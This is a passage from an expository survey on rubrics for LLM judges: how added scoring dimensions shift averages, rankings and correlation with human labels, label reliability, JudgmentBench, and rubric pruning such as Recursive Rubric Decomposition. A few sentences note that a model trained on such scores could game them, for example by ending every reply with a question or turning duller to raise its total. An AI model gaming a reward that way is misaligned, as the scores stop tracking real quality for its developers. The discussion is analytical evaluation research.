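The rubrics that models write often don't make clear what each score requires. In one GER-Eval example, GPT-4o defined creativity as originality and new ideas, with 1 for "not creative" and 5 for "highly creative". Two judges could accept that definition and still disagree about what deserves a 3. One of the human rubrics that Murugadoss and colleagues used is better because it gives a story 4 for logicality if it largely makes sense apart from one or two things, which a judge can point to.

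A definition of clarity or engagement also has to say who the reader is. A biomedical summary that explains every term is clearer to a patient but slower for a specialist to read. It helps to say what doesn't count, such as a cheerful tone or neat formatting.

The authors of *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* want to replace their vague labels with conditions that a rater can check. They also plan to measure how well people agree on the new labels before testing any judge against them. For conversations like those in USR, a developer could replace "engaging" with four yes/no statements:

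- The reply responds to a specific detail in the other person's last message.
- It adds a fact, opinion or example that hasn't come up yet.
- It gives the other person something to respond to, such as a question about the topic.
- It doesn't repeat an earlier message.

These statements are easier to apply than a score from 1 to 5, and a developer can see from a failed item what to fix. But they miss part of what people mean by "engaging". A one-line joke might fail the second and third statements and still be the best reply in the conversation, while a dull reply could pass all four. A model trained on these statements may learn to end every message with a question.

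Some researchers accept this loss. In *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents working on open scientific problems, scientists write rubrics that check necessary conditions. Most of the criticisms that these rubrics missed or misjudged required subjective evaluation, which the benchmark leaves to expert reviewers. For example, an automated judge struggles to tell a paper that builds on earlier work from one that merely cites it.

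A developer who still wants an engagement score can test the four statements on the USR replies, which people have already scored. If the replies that pass more statements aren't the ones people found more engaging, the statements measure something else and shouldn't be added under the name "engagement".

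## How an added dimension changes the total score and its correlation with human labels

Adding a dimension can make the total score worse even if the judge scores that dimension just as people would. Most developers average the dimensions, so a new one reduces the weight of the others and may double-count something they already cover. How much this matters depends on a few correlations that a developer can measure.

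### Level, spread and ranking

An added dimension can move all the scores up or down, shrink the differences between them or change their order. Answers X and Y from earlier scored 5 and 4 for accuracy, and both scored 4 for completeness. The table shows their averages with different added dimensions.

| Added to accuracy and completeness | X | Y | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.50 | 4.00 | X |
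| A dimension on which both score 5 | 4.67 | 4.33 | X |
| Clarity (X 4, Y 5) | 4.33 | 4.33 | Tie |
| Engagement (X 3, Y 5) | 4.00 | 4.33 | Y |
| Engagement and clarity | 4.00 | 4.50 | Y |

A dimension on which every answer scores 5 raises the averages and narrows the gap between X and Y from 0.50 to 0.33. It doesn't change the order of the answers or the Pearson and Spearman correlations with human labels. But if answers need an average of 4.25 to pass, Y fails without the added dimension and passes with it.

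The average score can also change without the spread between writers narrowing. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), LLM judges scored answers 0.074 of full marks higher when they had less guidance. On the five questions that separated the writers well, the typical spread between writers was 114% of its value under the full rubric. A rise in average scores after a rubric change is therefore weak evidence of whether the judge can still tell good answers from bad ones.

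Adding engagement and clarity together reverses the ranking. X falls from 4.5 to 4.0, and Y rises from 4.0 to 4.5. When all dimensions have equal weight, the two new ones make up half the total. X would keep its lead if they made up less than a quarter.

The reversal is a mistake only if people prefer X. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) gives a clear example of such a mistake, in which a wrong answer beats one that correctly names Paris as the capital of France because the wrong answer has a heading and a friendly closing. In another example, an answer that explains both the benefits and the drawbacks of longer hours loses to a less informative one because three overlapping criteria all reward the same recommendation. Y may also have benefited from overlap, if the judge's clarity and engagement scores both reflect its lively style.

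Under some ways of combining scores, such as Pareto dominance, an added dimension can't reverse which of two answers wins. Pareto dominance means that one answer beats another only if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. If X beats Y on accuracy and completeness, but the judge adds engagement and Y scores higher on it, neither answer wins. Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, used this rule to compare essays because they didn't know how much each sub-score should count. They found that cautious rules like this one tended to lower the agreement between LLM judges and people.

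### Spelling and register in Korean essays

The choice of criteria has the same effect on totals when people do the scoring. *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (Park and Han, 2026) analyses the scores that three university students of Korean language and literature gave to 30 argumentative essays, six written by school students and 24 by four LLMs. The rubric had 16 criteria worth 100 points in total.

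The LLM essays scored 18.35 points higher on average. Since the total is a plain sum, the differences on the 16 criteria add up to that gap. The table shows five of these differences.

| Criterion (maximum) | Students | LLMs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling norms (10) | 5.28 | 10.00 | +4.72 |
| Register suited to an essay (5) | 1.39 | 4.86 | +3.47 |
| Paragraph completeness (5) | 2.11 | 4.58 | +2.47 |
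| Natural Korean phrasing (5) | 3.89 | 2.71 | −1.18 |
| Creative content (10) | 4.44 | 1.39 | −3.06 |
| All 16 criteria (100) | 53.44 | 71.79 | +18.35 |

Spelling norms and register account for 8.19 points, or 45%, of the LLM essays' 18.35-point lead. Without them, the LLM essays would still lead by about 10 points out of 85.

All three readers gave every LLM essay full marks for spelling, so the criterion raises every LLM's score equally without changing their ranking. But it contributes more than any other criterion to the gap between LLMs and students. A developer therefore can't tell whether a dimension is harmless without knowing which texts it will be used on.

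The weights also affected the ranking. The rubric gave 40 points to content, 10 to organisation and 50 to expression. When Park and Han weighted the three parts equally, the LLM Solar moved from 1.8 points behind Llama 3.1 to 0.3 points ahead, while the student essays stayed last.

The sample is small, and the readers may have been influenced by who they thought had written each essay. They had helped to write the rubric after learning the sources of an earlier set, and they guessed the source of each essay while scoring it. They also agreed poorly about creative content, where the ICC for their averaged scores was 0.41, compared with 0.82 for the total. Park and Han compared rubric totals, not overall judgments, so we can't tell from their data whether the spelling criterion brought the totals closer to the readers' overall opinions of the essays.

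### When does an added dimension raise the correlation?

Suppose a judge scores accuracy and a developer wants to add engagement. Let a be the correlation of the accuracy scores with the human label, b the correlation of the engagement scores with the label, and r the correlation between the two sets of scores. To give both dimensions equal influence, the developer standardises them, which means rescaling each to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The label can be standardised in the same way. The correlation of the total with the label then follows in three steps:

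1. The covariance of two sets of scores measures how far they rise and fall together. For standardised scores it equals the correlation, and covariances add up, so the covariance of the total with the label is a + b.
2. The variance of the total is 1 + 1 + 2r. The term 2r is there because scores that rise and fall together make the total vary more.
3. The correlation is the covariance divided by the standard deviation of the total, which is the square root of its variance.

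correlation of the total = (a + b) / √(2 + 2r)

The table uses a = 0.6 and b = 0.3. The last column gives the share of answer pairs that the total would put in the right order. The formula for this share comes from *Ignoring information in binary choice with continuous variables* (Hogarth and Karelaia, 2004) and assumes normally distributed scores.

| Total | Correlation with label | Pairs in the right order |
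|---|---|---|
| Accuracy alone | 0.60 | 70% |
| With engagement, r = 0 | 0.64 | 72% |
| With engagement, r = 0.3 | 0.56 | 69% |
| With engagement, r = 0.9 | 0.46 | 65% |

Engagement predicts the label equally well in the last three rows, but adding it raises the total score's correlation with the label in one row and lowers it in the other two. At r = 0.9, the most useful information is in the cases where an answer's accuracy and engagement scores differ, and adding the two scores together hides those differences.

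Let a be accuracy's correlation with human labels, b engagement's correlation with them, and r the correlation between accuracy and engagement. With equal weights, adding engagement raises the total score's correlation with human labels only if b is greater than a × (√(2 + 2r) − 1). For a = 0.6, b must be above 0.25 at r = 0, above 0.37 at r = 0.3 and above 0.57 at r = 0.9. A dimension that overlaps heavily with accuracy therefore has to correlate with human labels almost as strongly as accuracy does to raise the total score's correlation.

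The same problem arises in hiring, when employers combine several tests to predict job performance. *Effects of predictor weighting methods on incremental validity* (2017) showed that two equally weighted tests can predict performance worse than the better test alone. Murphy (2019), in *Understanding how and why adding valid predictors can decrease the validity*, showed that whether this happens depends on the trade-off between how well the tests predict performance and how strongly they correlate with each other. This trade-off also determines the result for many other weightings that aren't ideal.

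### Adding a fifth dimension to four

For k standardised dimensions with equal weights, the formula becomes:

correlation of the total = (sum of the correlations with the label) / √(k + 2 × sum of the correlations between pairs)

Suppose each of four dimensions has a correlation of 0.5 with the label and with each of the others. There are six pairs of dimensions, so the total's correlation with the label is 2 / √(4 + 6), or 0.63. This is higher than for any single dimension because some of their errors cancel out. The table shows how different fifth dimensions would change the total's correlation with the label.

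| Fifth dimension's correlation with the other four | With the label | Total |
|---|---|---|
| No fifth dimension | – | 0.63 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.65 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.54 |
| 0 | 0.3 | 0.69 |

Adding a fifth dimension that predicts the human label as well as the other four, but is correlated with them, barely raises the total score's correlation with that label. A weaker predictor that is unrelated to the other four can raise it at least three times as much. To avoid lowering the total's correlation, an unrelated dimension needs a correlation of only 0.10 with the label, while one that correlates 0.5 with the other dimensions needs 0.45.

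If the dimensions overlap a lot, it may be better to use only one. Hogarth and Karelaia worked out when the best single predictor beats an equally weighted sum. With four dimensions, the best one beats the sum if its correlation with the label is more than a certain share of all four dimensions' correlations with the label added together. That share is 32% when the dimensions have an average correlation of 0.5 with each other, and 26% when the average is 0.9. Four equally good dimensions would each have a 25% share. So with sub-scores that overlap as much as those in the student-answer study, a dimension only slightly better than the rest would predict the label better than the total score does.

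Warr, Bartram and Brown (2005), in *Big Five validity*, compared the sales results of 287 salespeople in three studies with their scores on six personality scales that together measure conscientiousness. The individual scales had an average correlation of 0.11 with sales. Combining these weak measures into one score doubled the correlation to 0.22.

Three of the six scales (competitive, results-oriented and energetic) had a correlation of 0.27 with sales when combined without the other three. Those three, which covered qualities such as attention to detail, had average correlations with sales of 0.05 or less, and including them lowered the combined correlation to 0.22. Someone who looked only at the rise from 0.11 to 0.22 would conclude that all six scales belonged in the total.

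#### Scores with unequal spread

Developers rarely standardise a judge's scores before averaging them, so a dimension with a wider spread has more influence on the total. In the example with r = 0.3, the total had a correlation of 0.56 with the human labels. If the engagement scores vary twice as much as the accuracy scores, the correlation drops to 0.48. If they vary half as much, it rises to 0.60, the same as for accuracy alone.

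A rubric's stated weights can be misleading. In the Korean rubric, spelling and creative content were each worth 10 points, but spelling scores never varied among the LLM essays, so only creative content, of the two, affected the ranking.

### Can better weights prevent the harm?

With ideal weights, an added dimension can't lower the correlation across the whole population of texts, because a weight of zero restores the old total. For two standardised dimensions, the ideal weights are (a − rb) / (1 − r²) for accuracy and (b − ra) / (1 − r²) for engagement. The table again uses a = 0.6 and b = 0.3.

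| r | Correlation, equal weights | Correlation, ideal weights | Ideal weight for engagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.30 |
| 0.3 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.13 |
| 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.46 | 0.81 | −1.26 |

The weight becomes negative when b is less than r times a, even when all three correlations are positive. Paul Allison writes in *When Do Suppressor Effects Occur?* (2022) that he first told a colleague this was impossible. In his example, the correlations are a = 0.40, b = 0.20 and r = 0.60, which gives weights of 0.44 and −0.06. The slightly negative coefficient for clarity in DeepSeek's grading of student answers is the same kind of result.

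Giving a dimension a negative weight can improve prediction. If engagement scores mostly reflect the judge's general impression of an answer, subtracting them from the accuracy scores removes some of that impression. In the earlier example, adding the weak, overlapping fifth dimension lowers the correlation from 0.63 to 0.54 with equal weights, but would raise it to 0.74 with ideal weights.

These weights would still be a strange way to grade, because they take points off for engagement even though readers in this example slightly prefer engaging answers to dull ones. A model trained on the total could raise its score by becoming duller without becoming more accurate.

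#### Weights estimated from few labels

The ideal weights are unknown, so developers have to estimate them from texts people have already labelled. Hogarth and Karelaia simulated this with artificial data, estimating regression weights from 10 cases and testing them on 10 new ones. The table gives the share of pairs ranked in the right order for two of their settings, both with five predictors.

| Average correlation between predictors | Best predictor alone | Equal weights | Estimated weights, original cases | Estimated weights, new cases |
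|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 62% | 66% | 75% | 62% |
| 0.6 | 70% | 65% | 72% | 67% |

In both settings, the estimated weights performed best on the cases used to estimate them, but not on new cases. When the predictors overlapped heavily, using all five with estimated weights was worse than using the best one alone. But estimating five weights from ten cases is an extreme test, and a developer with a few hundred labels would lose much less on new cases.

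Statisticians disagree about how often estimating weights is worthwhile. Wainer (1976), in *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models*, proved that equal weights lose almost no accuracy under very general conditions. Dana and Dawes (2004), in *The Superiority of Simple Alternatives to Regression for Social Science Predictions*, recommended simple weights in almost every situation a social scientist is likely to encounter. Nelson (2018), in *Simpler Isn't Better*, found that regression weights predicted better in more realistic simulations.

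*VegaChat* (2026) describes a system that generates charts and an LLM judge that scores them on several dimensions. Learning the dimensions' weights from human ratings slightly improved the judge's agreement with people. On human ratings that were not used to learn the weights, the correlation was 0.06 higher than with equal weights and 0.02 higher than with weights the developers had chosen by hand.

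### Why do studies of extra criteria disagree?

Some studies that add criteria to a rubric report gains, some report losses, and others report no change. The formula predicts this variation if the added criteria differ in how well they correlate with human labels and how much they overlap with the existing criteria.

*C2* (2026) shows how gains and losses can cancel out. The researchers had a model write five rubrics for each example, rated the rubrics' quality, and then measured how accurately two judges picked the better answer.

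| Judge | No rubric | Random rubric | High-quality rubric | Low-quality rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 | 50.3% | 48.3% | 58.5% | 39.6% |
| Qwen3 | 61.0% | 62.4% | 74.7% | 49.3% |

Good generated criteria helped a lot and bad ones did about as much harm, so a study that used only random rubrics would have found that generated criteria make little difference. The same contrast could explain why judges on RubricBench kept improving with more human criteria but not with more attempts at generating their own.

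Overlap between criteria can explain why adding one sometimes changes nothing. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *CDRRM*, found that most examples in an existing dataset of generated rubrics had at least seven criteria. They deleted some of the criteria at random and retrained a judge on the rest. Accuracy was 95.65% before the deletions and never changed by more than 0.42 points. They concluded that many of the criteria were redundant. But retraining lets a judge adjust to the missing criteria, which a simple average can't do, and an accuracy of 95.65% left little room for any criterion to help.

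The effect of an added dimension also depends on what the human label rewards. Huynh and colleagues used two sets of human scores for the same essays. In one set, raters gave overall grades under guidelines to ignore conventions such as spelling, while the other set included a separate score for conventions. If a judge adds a spelling dimension, its total can correlate better with those overall grades only because better writers also tend to spell better. With a label that rewards correct spelling, the same dimension would look like a clear improvement.

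Some of the disagreement comes from studies that change a rubric's wording but not its dimensions. Huynh and colleagues found that examples and extra context tended to raise agreement with people, while more complex rubrics tended to lower it. *Agreement Without Alignment* cites earlier work on research reports in which concrete examples also improved agreement, but criteria expanded by an LLM reduced it. These changes affect how well the judge scores existing dimensions, so the studies aren't good evidence about adding new ones.

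A developer can check a proposed dimension before adding it by estimating b from the judge's new scores and existing overall labels, and r from the judge's scores alone. Getting enough labels is difficult. With 100 labelled texts, a measured b of 0.3 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.11 to 0.47. In the example with r = 0.3, engagement needed b to be above 0.37 to help, so 100 labels would be too few to tell whether to add it.

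## Whether human rubrics and human labels are a sound standard

Collecting more labels won't help if the labels are poor. When an LLM judge's engagement scores don't match people's ratings, engagement may be a useless dimension, or the raters may have been tired, missed a mistake or changed their standards partway through, as EvalGen's users did. A supporter of added dimensions can therefore blame a low correlation on the labels.

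LLM judges sometimes agree with people about as well as people agree with each other, which fits this defence. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), an LLM judge labelled how AI models respond to users who disagree with them. Its kappa with an expert was 0.52, compared with 0.54 between two experts. In *Beyond Social Pressure* (2026), which measures whether models give in when challenged, kappa was 0.395 between two people and 0.405 to 0.469 between people and the judge, although the two people had only 30 items in common. Both papers attribute much of the disagreement to distinctions that are hard to draw. But a judge that reaches human levels of agreement can still make mistakes that people don't.

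### Can a sensible criterion make agreement worse?

Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2025), in *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?*, found that it can, at least with a small judge. GPT-4o wrote yes/no checklists in six ways:

- from a basic prompt
- from a prompt that also told it to consider possible answers
- at half the basic length
- at one and a half times the basic length
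- by revising the basic checklist after criticising it
- from the prompt of an existing method

GPT-4o and seven open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters then acted as judges, with and without the checklists. No method of writing checklists was best for every judge.

The team also tried using a checklist only when a judge's repeated verdicts without one varied, a sign that it might be unsure. On pairs of answers from the LLMBar dataset, this selective use made a statistically significant difference in 20 of the 48 combinations of judge and checklist method, including all six for GPT-4o. On InFoBench, where judges scored single answers from 1 to 5, it made no significant difference in any of the 48.

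The reliability of the labels could explain this contrast. LLMBar's annotators agreed with each other more than 90% of the time, while the ratings of InFoBench's three experts had a correlation of only 0.35 on the easier questions and 0.52 on the harder ones. Labels that unreliable could hide a real benefit. The contrast could also come from the task, since InFoBench's experts scored single answers while LLMBar's annotators compared two, or from InFoBench's small sample of 250 answers.

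Furuhashi and colleagues then took the checklists that had moved the smallest judge, Qwen2.5 7B, away from the human scores, and removed one item at a time. About 40% of these removals brought the judge closer to the human scores again. Most of these effects were small, so the team read the 204 most harmful items and found 87% of them reasonable for the question.

Of the 102 most harmful generated items on InFoBench, 75 matched an item on the benchmark's human-written checklists, compared with 29 of the 56 helpful ones. So people gave scores that conflicted with criteria that they, or at least other people, had thought worth writing down. Furuhashi and colleagues suspect that the human scoring was inconsistent.

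Another possible explanation is that the judge, a 7-billion-parameter model, misapplied good criteria. Some checklist items were also too narrow. One question was which programming language a piece of code was in. People scored the answer 5, and so did Qwen without a checklist, but Qwen's score dropped when the checklist included whether the answer recognised the function "printf" as typical of C. Someone who only wanted the name of the language wouldn't need that, so the checklist seems to be at fault here.

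### JudgmentBench

If people's scores don't follow their own criteria, the criteria may be the weak part, and perhaps developers should ask only which answer is better. The strongest evidence for this comes from *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which compared scoring against a rubric with choosing the better answer on 30 legal tasks, such as drafting a closing checklist or finding the weaknesses in a motion. The tasks came from the legal AI company Harvey, and legal experts had written a separate rubric for each one.

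The team had texts written to set quality levels, so that neither method defined quality. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote intermediate, good and excellent answers to each task. The prompt specified the level for six qualities at once: analytical depth, precision, completeness, clear reasoning, judgment and nuance.

Fifty-one practising lawyers took part. For each task, a lawyer received one answer at each level and either scored all three with the rubric or compared them in pairs. This produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 preferences.

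When the team pooled the lawyers' judgments on each task, the order from the comparisons had an average rank correlation of 0.908 with the intended order, compared with 0.150 for the rubric scores. Comparisons were also faster, taking a median of 1.9 minutes against 4.7 for rubric scoring.

The gap between individual judgments was much smaller. The table shows how often a grader ranked two answers in the intended order, counting tied rubric scores as half.

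| Grader | Comparison | Rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyers | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.9% | 42.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 70.2% | 44.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.0% | 53.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 85.2% | 44.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.0% | 46.5% |

Pooling explains how 66.9% can turn into a correlation of 0.908. If 17 people are each right 67% of the time and make independent mistakes, their majority is right about 93% of the time. Pooling can't correct the rubric scores in the same way if the rubrics don't favour the better answers.

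All eight LLM graders in the study did better with comparisons. For GPT-5.4, the rubrics' deductions were a large part of the problem. The table shows GPT-5.4's average points.

| | Intermediate | Good | Excellent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points awarded | 9.4 | 9.9 | 10.3 |
| Points deducted | 1.9 | 2.3 | 3.0 |
| Total | 7.5 | 7.6 | 7.3 |

Removing the deductions raised the share of tasks on which GPT-5.4 scored the excellent answers above the intermediate ones from 37% to 83%. For the lawyers, the share rose only from 57% to 63%. Most of the lawyers' criteria didn't separate the levels at all. When Yang and colleagues compared answers from different levels on each criterion, about three-quarters of the scores were tied.

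#### Did the quality levels favour comparison?

The excellent answers were typically about twice as long as the intermediate ones. A rule that always picked the longer answer would have matched the intended order 99.3% of the time, more often than any grader in the table, so a high score on this test doesn't prove good legal judgment.

Yang and colleagues checked this by asking 12 of the lawyers to repeat 300 comparisons. The excellent answer stayed the same, but Claude rewrote the weaker answer to be longer than the excellent one. The lawyers then chose the excellent answer 43.7% of the time, down from 70.3%. If length helps a longer answer as much as it hurts a shorter one, they would have chosen the excellent answer about 57% of the time had the lengths been equal. On that assumption, length accounted for about two-thirds of the excellent answer's original advantage over chance.

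This may not be a bias, since a longer memo may cover more risks, and rewriting the weaker answer at greater length may have improved it. Still, 57% isn't far above the 54.2% for rubric scores, although the two figures come from different sets of answers and nobody rescored the lengthened ones with the rubrics.

The team also checked its quality levels by having GPT-5.4 compare pairs of answers. GPT-5.4 preferred excellent answers to good ones 69 times out of 100, and good answers to intermediate ones 67 times. A lawyer with over 30 years of experience also reviewed the approach, but the rubrics didn't have to pass a similar test of whether they could detect the levels. GPT-5.4's deductions might be correct, because a model asked for an excellent answer may not produce one, and a longer answer has more room for errors and irrelevant material.

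Another worry was that all six qualities rose together, which makes an overall impression unusually reliable. GPT-5.4 also graded answers that were strong on some qualities and weak on others, and comparisons still did better, by 58% to 45%. The lawyers didn't grade these mixed answers.

#### Can an overall judgment beat any list of criteria?

Supporters of overall judgment argue that experts can recognise qualities such as persuasive force but can't list them all in advance. If so, adding a dimension won't fix a rubric, because the next text may be good in a way the longer rubric also misses. A developer would then do better to rank texts by overall comparison and use the criteria only to explain the result.

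JudgmentBench supports only part of this. Unlike the lawyers who used rubrics, those who compared answers saw them side by side and didn't have to follow a list. No group compared answers criterion by criterion or gave each answer a single overall score, so the advantage may come from comparing answers rather than from judging each one as a whole.

The results by experience also fit poorly with the idea of unwritten expertise. Lawyers with 20 or more years in practice matched the intended order in only 55.7% of their comparisons, compared with 74.3% for those with four to seven years. Perhaps the senior lawyers cared less about length, or wanted something the six qualities didn't capture.

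In RubricBench, human criteria raised every judge's accuracy by at least 25 points over an overall judgment, which seems to contradict JudgmentBench. The two benchmarks use different kinds of answer pairs. In many RubricBench pairs the worse answer looks better, and a specific rubric stops a judge from being misled by appearance. In JudgmentBench the better answer was nearly always longer, so first impressions favored the better answer. An overall judgment is a good choice when impressive answers tend to be good, but a developer can't assume they are when models have learned to produce answers that look impressive.

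### Do experts prefer human-written rubrics?

In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) asked experts to judge the rubrics of ScholarQA-CS2, a benchmark for AI-written reports on computer science questions. These rubrics list the points a report should contain.

Five experts each chose five questions close to their own field. For each question, they first ranked reports from three AI systems and then ranked three rubrics:

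- a pooled rubric, the benchmark's own, for which a program collected key points from several sources and an LLM merged them
- an LLM-written rubric, which a model produced from its own knowledge
- a human-written rubric from an earlier project

The experts considered whether each rubric covered the important content, how complete it was and how useful it would have been for the ranking they had just done. In 50 head-to-head comparisons each, the pooled rubrics won 70%, the LLM-written ones 40% and the human-written ones 28%.

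This is evidence against assuming that people write the best rubrics, but the sample is only 25 questions and five people. The instructions favoured completeness, so a rubric could win by being longer. If the pooled rubrics drew on reports like those the experts had just read, the rubrics' points would also have looked familiar to them. The experts never tested whether a judge grades more accurately with the rubric they preferred. RubricBench did test accuracy, and found that judges were more accurate with human criteria.

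The experts' preferences were not a very reliable standard either. Two experts agreed on only 55.0% of pairs of reports, counting it as a disagreement when one called a tie and the other picked a winner. The judge agreed with them on 51.6% of pairs, and on 62.4% of those where the experts agreed with each other. Experts also weighted the same qualities differently. One expert's preferences followed coverage and relevance most closely, while another's depended more on whether citations supported the claims.

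This matters whenever an added dimension is tested against overall preferences. Hwang and colleagues had the experts write questions about their own research, rank the reports and rate each quality separately. The table shows how often the judge's scores for one quality agreed with the experts' rankings and with their ratings.

| Quality | Overall preference | Rating of the same quality |
|---|---|---|
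| Relevance | 22.7% | 54.7% |
| Coverage | 25.3% | 60.0% |
| Supporting citations | 49.3% | 50.7% |
| Claims with full support | 49.3% | 53.3% |

The judge's coverage scores agreed with the experts' coverage ratings in 60.0% of pairs, the best result in the table, but appeared to be of little use for predicting the experts' overall preferences. The judge seems to have measured coverage reasonably well, but the experts' preferences depended more on other things.

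### What else do human labels contain?

Separate ratings for each quality have problems of their own. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* looked closely at cases where judges and human labels disagreed. One of the judges was Jev, a model that returns a verdict with probabilities but writes no text. Several datasets seemed to contain something other than what their criteria describe:

- In USR, raters checked whether a reply made good use of a given fact. In 18 cases there was no fact to use, but the label was a pass every time. Jev failed 16 of the 18 replies.
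- In HelpSteer2, the correctness labels had a correlation of 0.94 with the helpfulness labels, so they say little about correctness in particular.
- In LFQA, a set of answers to everyday questions, raters called 50 of 120 answers entirely accurate. Jev gave that score to 12 of 118, and the LLM judges pointed out specific errors in some of the answers that raters had called accurate.
- In USR's two sets of conversations, the definition of "engaging" was the same, but raters gave the top score 59% of the time in one set and 35% in the other. The judges were about a level stricter than the raters in the first set and close to them in the second.

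Only the missing facts are clearly label errors. In the engagement example, people may have judged each reply against the others in its set, which is reasonable but means that the standard for engagement differs between the two sets. A developer who tests an engagement dimension on both would find that the same judge's scores fit one set much better than the other.

The raters who produced the LFQA labels probably shared an unwritten rule, such as giving full marks to an answer that is accurate enough for a casual reader. The paper presents this explanation as exploratory. Random carelessness can't explain the labels, because it should make the judge, Jev, disagree with them most where the raters were split. Jev instead gave the same accuracy score as the label for 46% of the answers on which raters were split and only 17% of those on which they were unanimous.

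LLM judges tend to share mistakes, so agreement among several of them isn't enough reason to overrule a label. When Jev was most confident and disagreed with the label, the other judges gave the same answer 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. This could mean that the label was wrong or that the judges shared a mistake.

Results on essays by learners of English suggest that LLM judges are sometimes at fault when they disagree with human labels. Three LLM judges gave the same score as the label only 14% to 30% of the time, and when they differed, they were nearly always too strict. Perplexity's Decider, a model of the same type as Jev, matched the label 51.0% of the time, almost as often as the two human raters matched each other (51.4%). The labels therefore followed a standard that a model could match.

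### Do poor labels rescue an added dimension?

Random errors in the labels lower every dimension's correlation with the label by the same factor. If the errors make up 36% of the variance in the labels, that factor is √0.64, or 0.8. In the earlier example, accuracy's correlation with the label would fall from 0.60 to 0.48 and engagement's from 0.30 to 0.24.

Noisy labels don't change the decision about engagement. With a correlation of 0.3 between the two dimensions, engagement's correlation with the labels had to reach 0.37 to improve an equally weighted total. With the noisy labels, this threshold also falls by a fifth, to 0.29, and engagement is still below it. Noise makes the correlations harder to estimate, so a developer needs more labels, but it doesn't make a harmful dimension useful. Nor is it evidence that a dimension with a correlation near zero measures anything.

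Errors that raters share are more serious, because they can make a bad dimension look good. If lawyers prefer longer answers, an LLM judge could add a "thoroughness" dimension, score it by length and match their preferences well. Correlation with human labels is weak evidence for that dimension until someone varies length separately, as Yang and colleagues did.

### What would show that a dimension is valid?

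Repeated ratings show how much of the disagreement is noise. If two independent sets of ratings correlate at 0.4, the average of five such sets would have a reliability of about 0.77, which makes it a much fairer test of the judge. But averaging doesn't remove a preference that all the raters share, so it wouldn't have solved the problem with length.

Expert adjudication can catch some of those shared errors. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) had people review benchmark labels that Jev or GPT-6 disputed, without telling them where each verdict came from. On 69 disputed items from JudgeBench, which covers subjects such as mathematics and coding, the reviewers sided with GPT-6 on 57 and with Jev on one. Most of these questions have a right answer that a reviewer can work out.

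For less objective qualities, adjudication often doesn't settle which answer is right. Hwang and colleagues showed their experts 151 passages on which they and the judge had disagreed about relevance. The experts kept their original answer in about one case in six. In the rest, they switched to the judge's answer or called the difference subjective. They switched less often on questions they had written themselves. They could see which answer was the judge's, and often its reasoning, so some may have switched because they found it persuasive. Reviewers should also check a sample of cases in which the judge and the label agree, since reviewing only disagreements can't reveal errors common to both.

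Checking scores against a later outcome avoids asking people for another opinion, but the outcome has to depend mainly on the text. Yang and colleagues rejected court results as a measure of legal briefs because a strong brief can lose on bad facts. Clarity is easier to test because a developer could have people read each text and answer questions about it, then check whether adding clarity scores to the judge's existing scores better predicts the number of correct answers. For engagement, the obvious outcome is whether people keep reading, although a misleading text can hold their attention as well as a good one.

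## Removing criteria that overlap or reward the wrong thing

Few developers can run a reading test or collect new human ratings for every criterion an LLM proposes. A third view is that a model may add criteria freely, as long as each one passes a test that takes less work before it counts. Removing criteria by a stated test is called pruning. It mostly targets criteria that every answer passes, those that repeat another criterion, and misaligned ones, which tend to favour the worse answer.

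A developer can spot a misaligned criterion only with some evidence about which answers are better. *PReMISE* (2026) uses pairs of answers that people have compared. It keeps a criterion only if the preferred answer scores higher on it in a large enough share of the pairs where it applies. This removes criteria such as brevity, which can give the two answers different scores in many pairs but may favour the preferred answer only about half the time. Developers without human labels need a substitute, such as a model they know to be stronger, and the quality of the pruning depends on the quality of that substitute.

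### Recursive Rubric Decomposition

Several later papers build on Recursive Rubric Decomposition (RRD), which William Shen and colleagues at Meta introduced in February 2026 in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*. It works in five steps:

1. Propose: an LLM reads the question and eight sample answers, four from GPT-4o and four from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and writes yes/no criteria.
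2. Split: if more than two of the eight answers satisfy a criterion, the LLM writes two narrower ones, because a criterion that most answers meet does little to tell them apart.
3. Check the direction: the method drops any criterion that prefers answers from a weaker model, Llama 3 8B, to answers from GPT-4o.
4. Check for overlap: an LLM rejects a new criterion if an existing one covers at least 70% of its meaning, or if the two contradict each other.
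5. Stop: the splitting and checking end once the checks have rejected 15 proposals.

RRD adds criteria as well as removing them, and the average rubric grew from 7.4 criteria to about 20 in the main experiment.

#### The bound on misjudged pairs

Shen and colleagues justify these steps with an upper limit on how often the rubric picks the wrong answer. Treat each criterion as a vote, +1 for one answer and −1 for the other. The proof makes two assumptions:

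- Every criterion does better than chance. Its average vote for the better answer, μ, is above zero.
- The errors have limited spread, and no two criteria make perfectly correlated errors.

The share of misjudged pairs is then at most exp(−D² / 2V). D is the weighted sum of the μ values, and V is the variance of the weighted errors. For m equally weighted criteria with the same μ, the same error variance σ² and the same correlation ρ between their errors, this becomes:

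share of misjudged pairs ≤ exp(−mμ² / (2σ² × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]))

Adding criteria lowers the limit, but by less when the criteria make the same mistakes. The table shows the limit when each criterion picks the better answer 70% of the time (μ = 0.4) and σ² is 1, the maximum for such votes.

| Criteria | Unrelated errors (ρ = 0) | Correlated errors (ρ = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45% | 75% |
| 20 | 20% | 72% |
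| 40 | 4% | 70% |

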